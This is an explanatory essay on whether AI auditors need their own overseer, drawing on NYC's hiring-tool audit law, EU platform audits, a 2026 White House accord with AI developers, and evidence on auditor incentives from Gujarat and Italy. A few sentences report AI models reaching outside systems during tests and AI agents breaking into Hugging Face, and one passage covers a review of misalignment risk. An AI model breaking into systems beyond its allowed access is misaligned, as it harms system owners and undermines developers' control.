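# Whether AI Auditors Need Their Own Regulator

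## What is an AI auditor, and what would regulating one involve?

An AI auditor is a person or firm outside the company that builds or uses an AI system, who examines the system, or the controls around it, and reports a judgement. The company being audited is the client and usually pays for the audit. Several laws already rely on such auditors. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for bias before their first use and every year afterwards, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list both laws and point out that auditors in some other trades have their own overseers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the United States and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) in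 Britain oversee the accountants who audit company accounts. Whether AI auditors need a similar overseer is still debated as a matter of policy, and people in the debate often use the same words for different things.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an auditor as someone who compares how a product behaves with a clearly stated expectation, standard or claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, divides the work into verification and evaluation. Verification determines whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An auditor may do both, working systematically and from evidence so that others can rely on the result.

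### Who examines, and what they examine

Internal reviewers are the company's own staff and have the best view of its code and data. Their findings sometimes lead the company to act. For example, Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the field, describes that case, which made headlines in 2018, as an exception. Outsiders seldom learn what internal reviewers found or whether anyone acted on it.

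In a paid outside audit, another firm does the work under contract. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired ORCAA, the writer Cathy O'Neil's consultancy. ORCAA studied HireVue's documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue then required readers to accept a nondisclosure agreement before seeing the final report.

Researchers, journalists and campaigners also examine AI systems without any contract or fee. In the best-known case, the investigative newsroom ProPublica analysed a score that American courts used to predict reoffending, and showed that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Such outsiders choose their own targets and publish what they like, but they can usually study only what is visible from outside.

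Researchers define "third-party audit" differently. Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) reserve the term for audits by people who have no contract with the company. Cen and Alur do the same, and call hired auditors "external". Raji and colleagues (2022) use it for audits by independent organisations that a company engages, such as the non-profit that Facebook asked to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Raji also co-wrote the Costanza-Chock paper. Proposals to regulate AI auditors mostly concern those paid by the company they audit, whatever they are called.

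AI audits vary in what they examine as well as in who conducts them. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together Britain's competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications regulators. Its paper *Auditing algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a social media platform that uses an algorithm to catch hate speech. One auditor might create simulated users, have them post harmful, harmless and ambiguous messages, and see which ones the algorithm removes. Another might study the algorithm's training data and the goal its designers set for it. Both would be testing the model. A third might audit the company's controls without examining the algorithm, checking whether the company's definition of hate speech matches the legal one and whether a person reviews doubtful cases.

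Certification adds a formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a named standard or legal requirement, so it needs a standard that someone can test against. The DRCF argues that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can supply advice but no assurance. An AI certificate also covers only one use of a system at one moment, and some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily.

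These differences matter because a good result on one kind of examination is weak evidence of good results on the others. A model may pass every test of its answers while its developer guards it so poorly that thieves can copy it. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessors of the leading developers concentrated on models and rarely looked at how the companies governed themselves.

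### The chain, and the powers an overseer may hold

A developer builds a system, an auditor examines it, an accreditor examines the auditor, and a regulator with legal powers may oversee them all. Much of this chain already exists in Britain for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A company sets up the policies and responsibilities that the standard requires and asks a certification body to check them. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, assesses the certification body against a separate standard for such bodies. In 2025, UKAS had already chosen its first group of certification bodies, and 12 more organisations were pursuing applications.

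In debates about AI, a "regulator" is usually a body that supervises the companies that make or use AI, but it can also be an oversight body that supervises the auditors. These roles can mix under the EU's AI Act. Depending on the product and the standards available, either the provider assesses its own high-risk system or a notified body does. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that an EU state designates to certify products before sale.

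The mildest power an oversight body can hold is to keep a register. Registering auditors shows who they are and where they are based, but not whether they are competent, unless the rules add a test. Registration can also be voluntary. *FRC launches applications for sustainability assurance list* (Umesh, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the FRC opened applications for a voluntary public register of firms that check companies' sustainability reports.

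Accreditation involves an assessment but is voluntary. An accredited language school has shown an outside assessor that it teaches competently, but other schools can still take students without accreditation. Licensing makes approval compulsory. A taxi driver, for example, needs a licence to carry paying passengers, and the authority that granted it can take it away.

An oversight body with inspection powers can examine an auditor's files to see what the auditor tested and how. It may also order a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the audit to see whether the first result was right. Finally, it might punish careless work with a fine, suspension or removal from the register.

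The powers are listed from weakest to strongest, but they depend on one another. A body that can fine auditors but not inspect them will learn of bad work only when somebody complains or something goes wrong. Removal from a voluntary register does an auditor little harm if clients never consult it. The names of the powers can also mislead. "Professional registration" in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is much closer to a licence than to a simple list of names, because it means that an authority has tested a person's skills against professional standards, as happens with dentists and lawyers.

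British regulators were discussing most of these powers by 2022. The DRCF had interviewed academics, start-ups, campaigners and officials, some of whom feared a "wild west" in which anybody could set up as an algorithm auditor. Its discussion paper suggested that some regulators might accredit organisations to carry out audits. Regulators would then need to do fewer audits themselves, and people might trust the audited systems more. But the paper warned that accreditation could weaken accountability unless auditors also had to be open about their work. In a passage on auditors who fall under a client's influence, it went further and suggested licensing or accrediting auditors, with ways to fine them or stop them operating. The DRCF said at the top of the document that none of this was policy, but the paper was an early official acknowledgement that auditors, as well as algorithms, might need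 supervision.

According to the same paper, a regulator that relies on auditors loses some control over how systems are checked, which weakens regulation, but it can have far more systems checked than its own staff could reach. Whether this tradeoff is a good one depends on the auditors.

### What AI auditors said in 2022, and what has changed

The first broad evidence about those auditors came from Costanza-Chock and colleagues. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, interviewed leading figures, and sent a survey to contacts at every organisation. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit of an AI system. Ninety respondents were in the United States, 18 in the EU and 16 in the UK, and only three were regulators. The survey describes a small English-speaking profession in its early days, and its percentages are often based on about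 45 answers.

Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and the head of internal audit at a social media company told the researchers that there were "literally no standards". Three-quarters of respondents described regulation of AI audits as absent or barely present. They split almost evenly over whether a law should define what an audit is. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing firm called Parity, worried that requiring an "audit" by law without defining it would attract a rush of dishonest businesses. O'Neil worried that a legal definition would be too narrow. Both concerns are reasonable, and an oversight body that wrote standards would have to guard against both problems.

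None of the internal auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of hired external auditors and half of the unpaid ones did. A journalist who collected data from websites to audit algorithms named US computer-crime law as the biggest obstacle. The concern had some basis. The DRCF reports that New York University researchers studying political disinformation on Facebook received legal threats in 2020 and lost their accounts the following year.

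When respondents ranked 13 possible measures, a legal requirement to undergo audits came first. Formal accreditation of auditors, which 75 people ranked last, finished in the bottom three, as did a central body to oversee AI systems. These results are weak evidence against an AI audit regulator. A low ranking shows that people wanted other things sooner, which is understandable when many auditors could not get companies to agree to an audit at all. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents had never worked on an audit, and the central body in the question would have overseen AI systems, not auditors.

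Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended a formal system for evaluating and potentially accrediting auditors, because many auditors doubted the rigour of their peers. They warned that accreditation could become a rubber stamp, and that it could shut out the journalists, academics and community groups who had exposed some of the worst harms. The risk of shutting them out is greatest with licensing, since a carelessly drafted rule that only approved persons may audit AI would apply to news organisations such as ProPublica as well as to consultancies.

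Since then, AI auditing has grown faster than the rules for auditors. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which includes auditing, testing and related services, and valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024. Independent providers made up a fairly small part of it. Officials admitted that the quality of the market's products and services was unclear. They considered certifying or registering individuals, certifying firms' methods, and accrediting firms. They judged the market too immature to benefit fully from the last two, and thought it might be premature to create a regulated professional body straight away. The government chose to start with a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by June 2026 BCS, the chartered institute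 for IT, was leading the work on professional standards, and techUK, a trade association, was representing industry.

Access has improved slightly. Brundage and colleagues report that a few government institutes have seen internal documents and models' written reasoning, but that at the end of 2025 most outside assessors of leading developers could still only send a model questions and read its answers. Companies chose whether to take part, and they could heavily influence what an assessor with inside information examined and published.

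Research on methods also remains scattered. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems made of several connected parts, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be, which the reviewers attributed to the probable lack of enforceable standards. Two-thirds of the audits existed only as concepts or proposals, so the review shows more about how researchers think about auditing than about what paying clients receive.

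### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

AI auditing has two possible gaps. Nobody may be able to punish a bad auditor, and a good auditor may be unable to make the client act. A house survey can fail in similar ways. If a surveyor misses rot in the roof beams and no one can discipline the surveyor, the next customer runs the same risk. If the surveyor reports the rot but the homeowner does nothing, the roof may still fall in, but preventing that requires a very different remedy.

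In their breakdown of audit systems, Raji and colleagues separate qualifications and conduct rules for auditors from what has to happen after an audit. They warn that companies could ignore the results. The 2022 survey suggests that this was already common, since four in five auditors had recommended changes that the client never made. Of 43 auditors who answered, 28 had no commitment from the client to fix problems within a set time, and 23 had no power to require specific changes before a system went into use.

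The powers described above all apply to the auditor, so an oversight body could hold every one of them without narrowing the second gap. Closing that gap requires authority over the client. The DRCF suggested, for example, that regulators with suitable powers could forbid a company to use a system until it had dealt with the harm an audit found. Such a rule would make the first gap more serious, because a careless auditor's mistake could then keep a sound system off the market or leave a dangerous one on it.

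Sixteen of the 43 auditors could not publish a report when they needed to. If a client keeps an audit private and its system later injures someone, the public cannot know whether the auditor missed the fault or the client read about it and carried on.

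## What happens now when an AI audit is bad or ignored?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who screen applicants with software to publish a summary of their latest audit, so outsiders can see what the auditor concluded. Researchers and state officials have studied how the law works and found that very little happens to anyone when an audit is missing or poor.

### Hiring tools in New York

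The law requires employers and employment agencies to have their hiring and promotion tools audited for bias every year. Almost anyone may be the auditor. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, defines an independent auditor as someone who exercises objective and impartial judgement. The definition excludes anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor, has a direct or material financial stake in either, or helped to build, distribute or use the tool. It does not mention training or experience, and the department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

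At a minimum, the auditor has to calculate impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for jobs, and the tool passes 80 of the men and 45 of the women to the next round. The men's rate is 40% and the women's is 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

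Under the "four-fifths rule", an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination, though not proof of it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but someone has to bring a case under them.

The ratio also depends on which applicants the auditor counts. If the figures above cover a full year, and the tool passed 36 of 100 men and 27 of 75 women in the second half, both rates for those six months are 36%. An audit of that period alone would report a perfect ratio of 1. The city's guidance allows employers to limit the data to a period or region, as long as the audit explains why. An audit may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in this example means six people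 or fewer. When there are too few real applicants for a meaningful result, the auditor may use test data, for which the department has set no requirements.

Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave other large choices to the auditor or to whoever writes standards, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore report different results for the same tool, and a reader would struggle to tell either of them from a careless auditor. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) report in *Auditing Work* that people working under the law described great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about what makes someone a legitimate auditor.

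Any fine falls on the employer. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation could in theory lead to fines of up to $547,500 a year. The vendor that built the tool has no duty to have it audited, although it may arrange an audit that its customers then rely on. The law provides no penalty for the auditor. If an audit does not meet the rules, it is the employer who has used a tool without a valid audit.

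The threat of a fine does not seem to have produced many audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students, acting as job seekers, searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

Some of the 95% of employers that posted no audit may have been complying with the law. The city's definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets this definition, so two companies can run the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool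 is outside the law, or might have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether the absence of a posted audit is lawful.

Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results also had good reason not to publish them, because a ratio of 0.6 could lead to a discrimination case costing far more than the city's fine. Because only 18 employers published audits, and each chose to, the results are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

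Enforcement has been no better. The law relied on complaints to start an investigation, but when the researchers wrote, they knew of no complaint to the department. Applicants could not sue under the law either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an examination of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

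*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an account by a company in the field, reports counts that explain why. The department had reviewed audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made 12 test calls to the city's 311 information line, and operators sent only three of them to the right place. The department had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Since most of the test calls didn't reach the right place, that low number is weak evidence that applicants were content. Most applicants also can't know that a tool rejected them, let alone that its audit was defective.

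The Comptroller in effect rechecked the department's work, and the result is the best evidence so far that a second review of AI audits can find things the first reviewer missed. But it tested the department more than the auditors. A reader of a published summary can spot an expired date or a missing group, but would need the auditor's files to discover that the auditor had used the wrong applicant records. The law gives nobody a routine right to inspect those files.

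The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and more reviews that are not prompted by a complaint. These measures should help it catch employers that break the law, but they will give it no power over an auditor who has done defective audits for five companies and is now selling to a sixth.

### The largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more of auditors and much more of the companies they audit. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for a yearly audit. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks from its service, such as the spread of illegal content. Much of this involves algorithms that recommend or remove posts, but the audit also covers the company's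 controls.

Auditors must have proven expertise in risk management and relevant technical skills, and the Act restricts their other business with the company they audit. Within those limits, the company chooses its own auditor. It must give the auditor access to its data and premises, and must not try to influence the auditor's conclusions. Large accounting firms carried out most of the first round of audits, and the reports came out in late 2024. The Act does not set up a system for licensing or accrediting auditors.

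The Act is strongest when a client would prefer to ignore an audit. Every report must give an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or comes with comments, the auditor recommends specific changes, and the company has a month to adopt a written response. The company may reject a recommendation, but it must justify the decision and describe any alternative steps it will take. It sends the audit and the response to regulators and publishes both, with confidential passages removed. New York has no comparable requirement, so an employer there can publish a very poor impact ratio without explaining it.

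The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. If a company ignores a negative audit, the Commission can use the published findings to decide what to investigate.

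An auditor faces much less risk of punishment. When the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand information from the auditing firm as well as the platform, and it can fine the firm up to 1% of turnover for incorrect or misleading answers. But an auditor who tests too little, describes the tests accurately and gives a favourable opinion has not obviously broken any rule in the Act that carries a penalty for auditors. An accountant might still face discipline from a professional body, since accountants' ethical codes cover work other than company accounts, but a technology consultancy doing the same audit may not belong to such a body.

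### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later government statements) signed an accord that gives outside auditors a part in the safety of the most capable AI models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a two-page document and links its wording on hacking to recent disclosures by three signatories, whose models had reached outside systems during tests.

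The signatories promised four layers of protection. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team that checks those controls. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

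Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces the one-sentence promise about auditors. Each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so if it designs a weak control, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works as designed. An auditor could also examine the controls without testing a model.

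The accord does not define "independent" or explain who qualifies as an auditor. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and so stands to gain from stricter rules. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm for a narrow set of tests and receive a favourable report, which customers could then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Using a weak or narrow audit to look safer or fairer than the evidence justifies is usually called "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing. It can happen without anyone lying, because the auditor can describe the work accurately in the report while the client advertises only that it passed.

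Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships with clients, and independent review of their work. Desai also wants reports to state what the assessor left out as well as what the assessor found. Another commentary by a working auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them by doing less. Auditors stand to gain from rules that raise the price of auditing or keep out competitors, but the argument is plausible because a buyer who cannot tell a thorough audit from a shallow one will be tempted by the cheaper quote.

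The accord had no timetable for two months. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee.

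On this timetable, the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards they will test against. This could work well if the auditors criticise the draft standards, but it could also mean that a company signs a contract for an audit and decides later what the audit will cover. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every date on the list without a completed audit.

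Even the auditor's task has shifted a little. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". This is a continuing job that involves the model itself, while the accord called for an assessment of controls. A developer could reasonably hire quite different firms for the two jobs.

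A company that breaks these promises faces no fine. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that day that he said the companies would be "policing each other". The document leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law. Until then, only a company's internal team and its board committee have a stated duty to see that it fixes its problems. The committee can be a real check, since it can question executives and demand changes, but its members still owe their positions to the company. The accord does not assign anyone to check the auditors.

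Outside evaluators can also embarrass a developer. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had no legal power to demand evidence or to make Anthropic change anything. Its influence came from publishing the review, which lets customers, officials and other researchers weigh the criticisms and ask the company to answer them. Publishing also lets others correct METR's own reasoning. These checks are useful, but they work only when a developer gives an evaluator enough access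 to write an informative review and lets it publish the result. They are also slower and less certain than an order from a regulator.

### What ordinary law can do

An auditor who lies to the public can face legal action even without rules written for AI auditors. TRUSTe, an American company, certified websites' privacy practices and let them display its seal. It told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company.

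TRUSTe settled the case by agreeing to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check, and accepting an order that forbade it to misrepresent how it certified companies. The FTC did not need a special law about privacy certifiers, because deceiving consumers is unlawful in any trade.

The FTC's case against TRUSTe was relatively easy because TRUSTe had made a precise promise that investigators could compare with its records. If TRUSTe had carried out every yearly check but done each one badly, the FTC would have had to show that the checks fell short of what TRUSTe had led consumers to expect. That is much harder when a certifier says only that it "assesses" privacy or safety, so this kind of consumer law may even encourage auditors to promise less. The FTC also does not routinely examine certifiers' files, and TRUSTe's alleged failures went on for about seven years.

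The same law might give voluntary pledges some force. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls when none had, the FTC could treat that as deception, regardless of the accord's status. But it might not do so. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and left out the FTC.

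Contract law mainly helps the client. A company that pays for 50 tests and receives 30 can sue the auditor or refuse to pay, although audit contracts often cap what the auditor would owe. But a client that wanted a clean report and got one has little reason to complain that the auditor was too lenient. Contracts are a more promising remedy when audits are ignored. An auditor can ask the client to agree in advance to fix serious faults by a certain date, though the 2022 survey of auditors found that most get no such commitment. A large customer can also refuse to buy a system until the developer has fixed its serious faults.

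People outside the contract have to rely on negligence law, which can require compensation for harm caused by carelessness. Courts have protected auditors from most such claims for financial losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accounts that an accounting firm had certified for a company that was in fact insolvent. New York's highest court held that the accountants did not owe the lender compensation for negligence, though they might for fraud. The judges feared that a single mistake could otherwise expose a firm to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords took a similar view of investors who relied on a company's audited accounts. Some American states are more generous to people the auditor knew would rely on the work.

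A job applicant rejected by a biased tool would be in a weak position under these cases. The auditor never dealt with the applicant, who probably never read the audit, and the loss is financial rather than physical. Someone physically hurt by a certified system might have a stronger claim. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. She alleged that the magazine had not examined them properly. An AI auditor who publicly certified a medical or driving system could face a similar argument, though it is unclear how a court would apply *Hanberry* to AI.

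So far, the prominent lawsuits have targeted developers. Duball, for example, reports a class action against OpenAI over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Someone suing an auditor would also have to prove that a careful auditor would have found the fault. Accountants have long had detailed professional standards that a court can use to judge carelessness. An AI auditor accused of testing too little can reply, often correctly, that nobody had agreed how much testing was enough.

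## Why might auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client who pays for the audit. The White House accord leaves that risk in place, because each developer hires its own auditor.

A simple calculation shows when leniency pays. Let V be the profit from future business that a lenient report protects, p the chance that someone catches the auditor, and S everything the auditor would then lose, including fines, compensation and other clients. An auditor who cares only about money will be lenient when

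V > p × S

Suppose a lenient report protects $2 million of an auditor's future profit and has a 2% chance of being detected. The penalty must exceed $100 million to deter the auditor, because 2% of $100 million is $2 million. If an oversight body rechecks enough audits to raise the chance of detection to 25%, the penalty only has to exceed $8 million.

Few firms that specialise in AI auditing could pay a $100 million fine. If the whole firm is worth $20 million, its owners can lose only about $20 million, however large the fine. The chance of detection then has to reach 10% before strictness is more profitable than leniency. For small firms, more checking can therefore deter leniency even when bigger fines would not. Another approach is to shrink V by preventing the client from rehiring or dismissing the auditor, who then has much less business to protect.

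The formula leaves out much of what influences auditors. Many take pride in their work and would report a fault even if it lost them money. A reputation for strictness can help or hurt an auditor, since customers who rely on audits may value it while clients who want an easy pass look for someone lenient. Auditors may also favour a client without realising it.

Some bad audits are honest mistakes unrelated to V. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a kind specific to AI. If an auditor's AI tool is built on the same underlying model as the client's system, it is likely to have the same blind spots. Heavy penalties would not prevent such mistakes, and they might drive careful auditors out of the business.

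### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The experiment covered 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, around the state's two largest cities. Since 1996 the state had required such plants to hire a private firm each year to audit their pollution. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

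The written rules for auditors were strict, but the regulator thought the audit reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. The usual price was too low to cover all the measurements, so some auditors probably skipped them.

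The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these visits were within ten days of the audit.

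In the second year, the fund also based auditors' pay on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some plants under the old system. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The auditors' results were especially inaccurate for airborne particles, putting 7% of plants over the limit when the back-checks put 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. A reading in that range let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

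The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because the same firms, though perhaps not the same people, became more honest when the incentives changed. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once, and firms in this position reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied.

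The plants in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. This difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

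Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so they had less reason to fear an honest audit.

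The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these estimates tentative.

### What the state had to do, and what may not carry over to AI

The regulator did little of the new work. The researchers drew the auditors' names and raised the money, and the colleges carried out the back-checks. A private body could do all of this if its members agreed.

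But the plants had to accept the assigned auditor, because the regulator wrote to tell them so and could legally close a plant that filed no audit. It could also strike off auditors and punish polluters. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the new system filed no report in each year, though some of them had closed or said the rules did not cover them. A permanent scheme would also need a permanent source of money. A voluntary fund would tend to lose the clients who most wanted a lenient auditor, so a public authority would probably have to make everyone pay.

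The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that accuracy pay had an effect, because the pollution auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the earlier trend, when it began. But accuracy pay began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

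Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If clients chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business even with back-checks. An assigned auditor who was paid very little could not afford to take the measurements. The results from Gujarat would give little support to an AI law that copied only one of these parts.

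Even the full set of reforms might work less well for AI. In Gujarat, the auditors and the back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places by the same methods, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and adequacy has no agreed unit of measurement. Two careful auditors could disagree, or the second could find that the developer had changed the system since the first audit. Paying auditors to match the second opinion might then teach them to guess what the second auditor would write.

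Back-checks are more promising for narrow tasks. For instance, anyone with the same applicant records can recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio. How useful back-checks are for broader tasks depends on whether anyone can tell a good AI audit from a bad one.

The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other industries and that, over a longer period, the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors.

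### Who should choose the auditor, and who should pay?

Raji and colleagues treat how an auditor is chosen, how the auditor is paid and whether auditors must rotate as separate decisions in designing an audit system. Other industries have made these decisions in different ways. In the United States, public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private firms test children's toys. Whether a company pays for its own inspection usually depends on whether the inspector is public or private.

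Central payment seems to have the least evidence of its own. It stops a client from withholding the fee after a bad report, but if the client still picks the auditor, V hardly changes. The nearest test comes from credit ratings. A study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake, as the formula predicts. But investors chose to pay for the second agency's ratings, and it is hard to see who would volunteer to pay for an audit that mainly protects job applicants or the public.

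The evidence for random assignment is better. In 2011, during a debt crisis, Italy decided to stop letting mayors choose their towns' auditors. As each auditor's three-year term ended, a local office of the interior ministry drew a replacement at random from a list. The terms ended at different times, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that already had a randomly drawn auditor with towns still waiting for one.

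Under the old system, 57% of auditors got a second term, compared with 1% under the new one. Towns with randomly drawn auditors raised their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The gains were larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still get a second, which suggests that wanting to be reappointed had made auditors more lenient. National rules kept auditors' pay within narrow limits before and after the change, so random assignment can work without a central fund, at least where the client has little say over the fee.

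Vannutelli measured the health of the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits. Italian municipal auditors also advise on budgets, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice. According to a later summary, the effects grew with the auditor's expertise, and Vannutelli suggests a possible trade-off between an auditor's independence and knowledge of the client. Italy partly dealt with this by requiring auditors of larger towns to have more experience. The reform also had powerful opponents, and in 2019 large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

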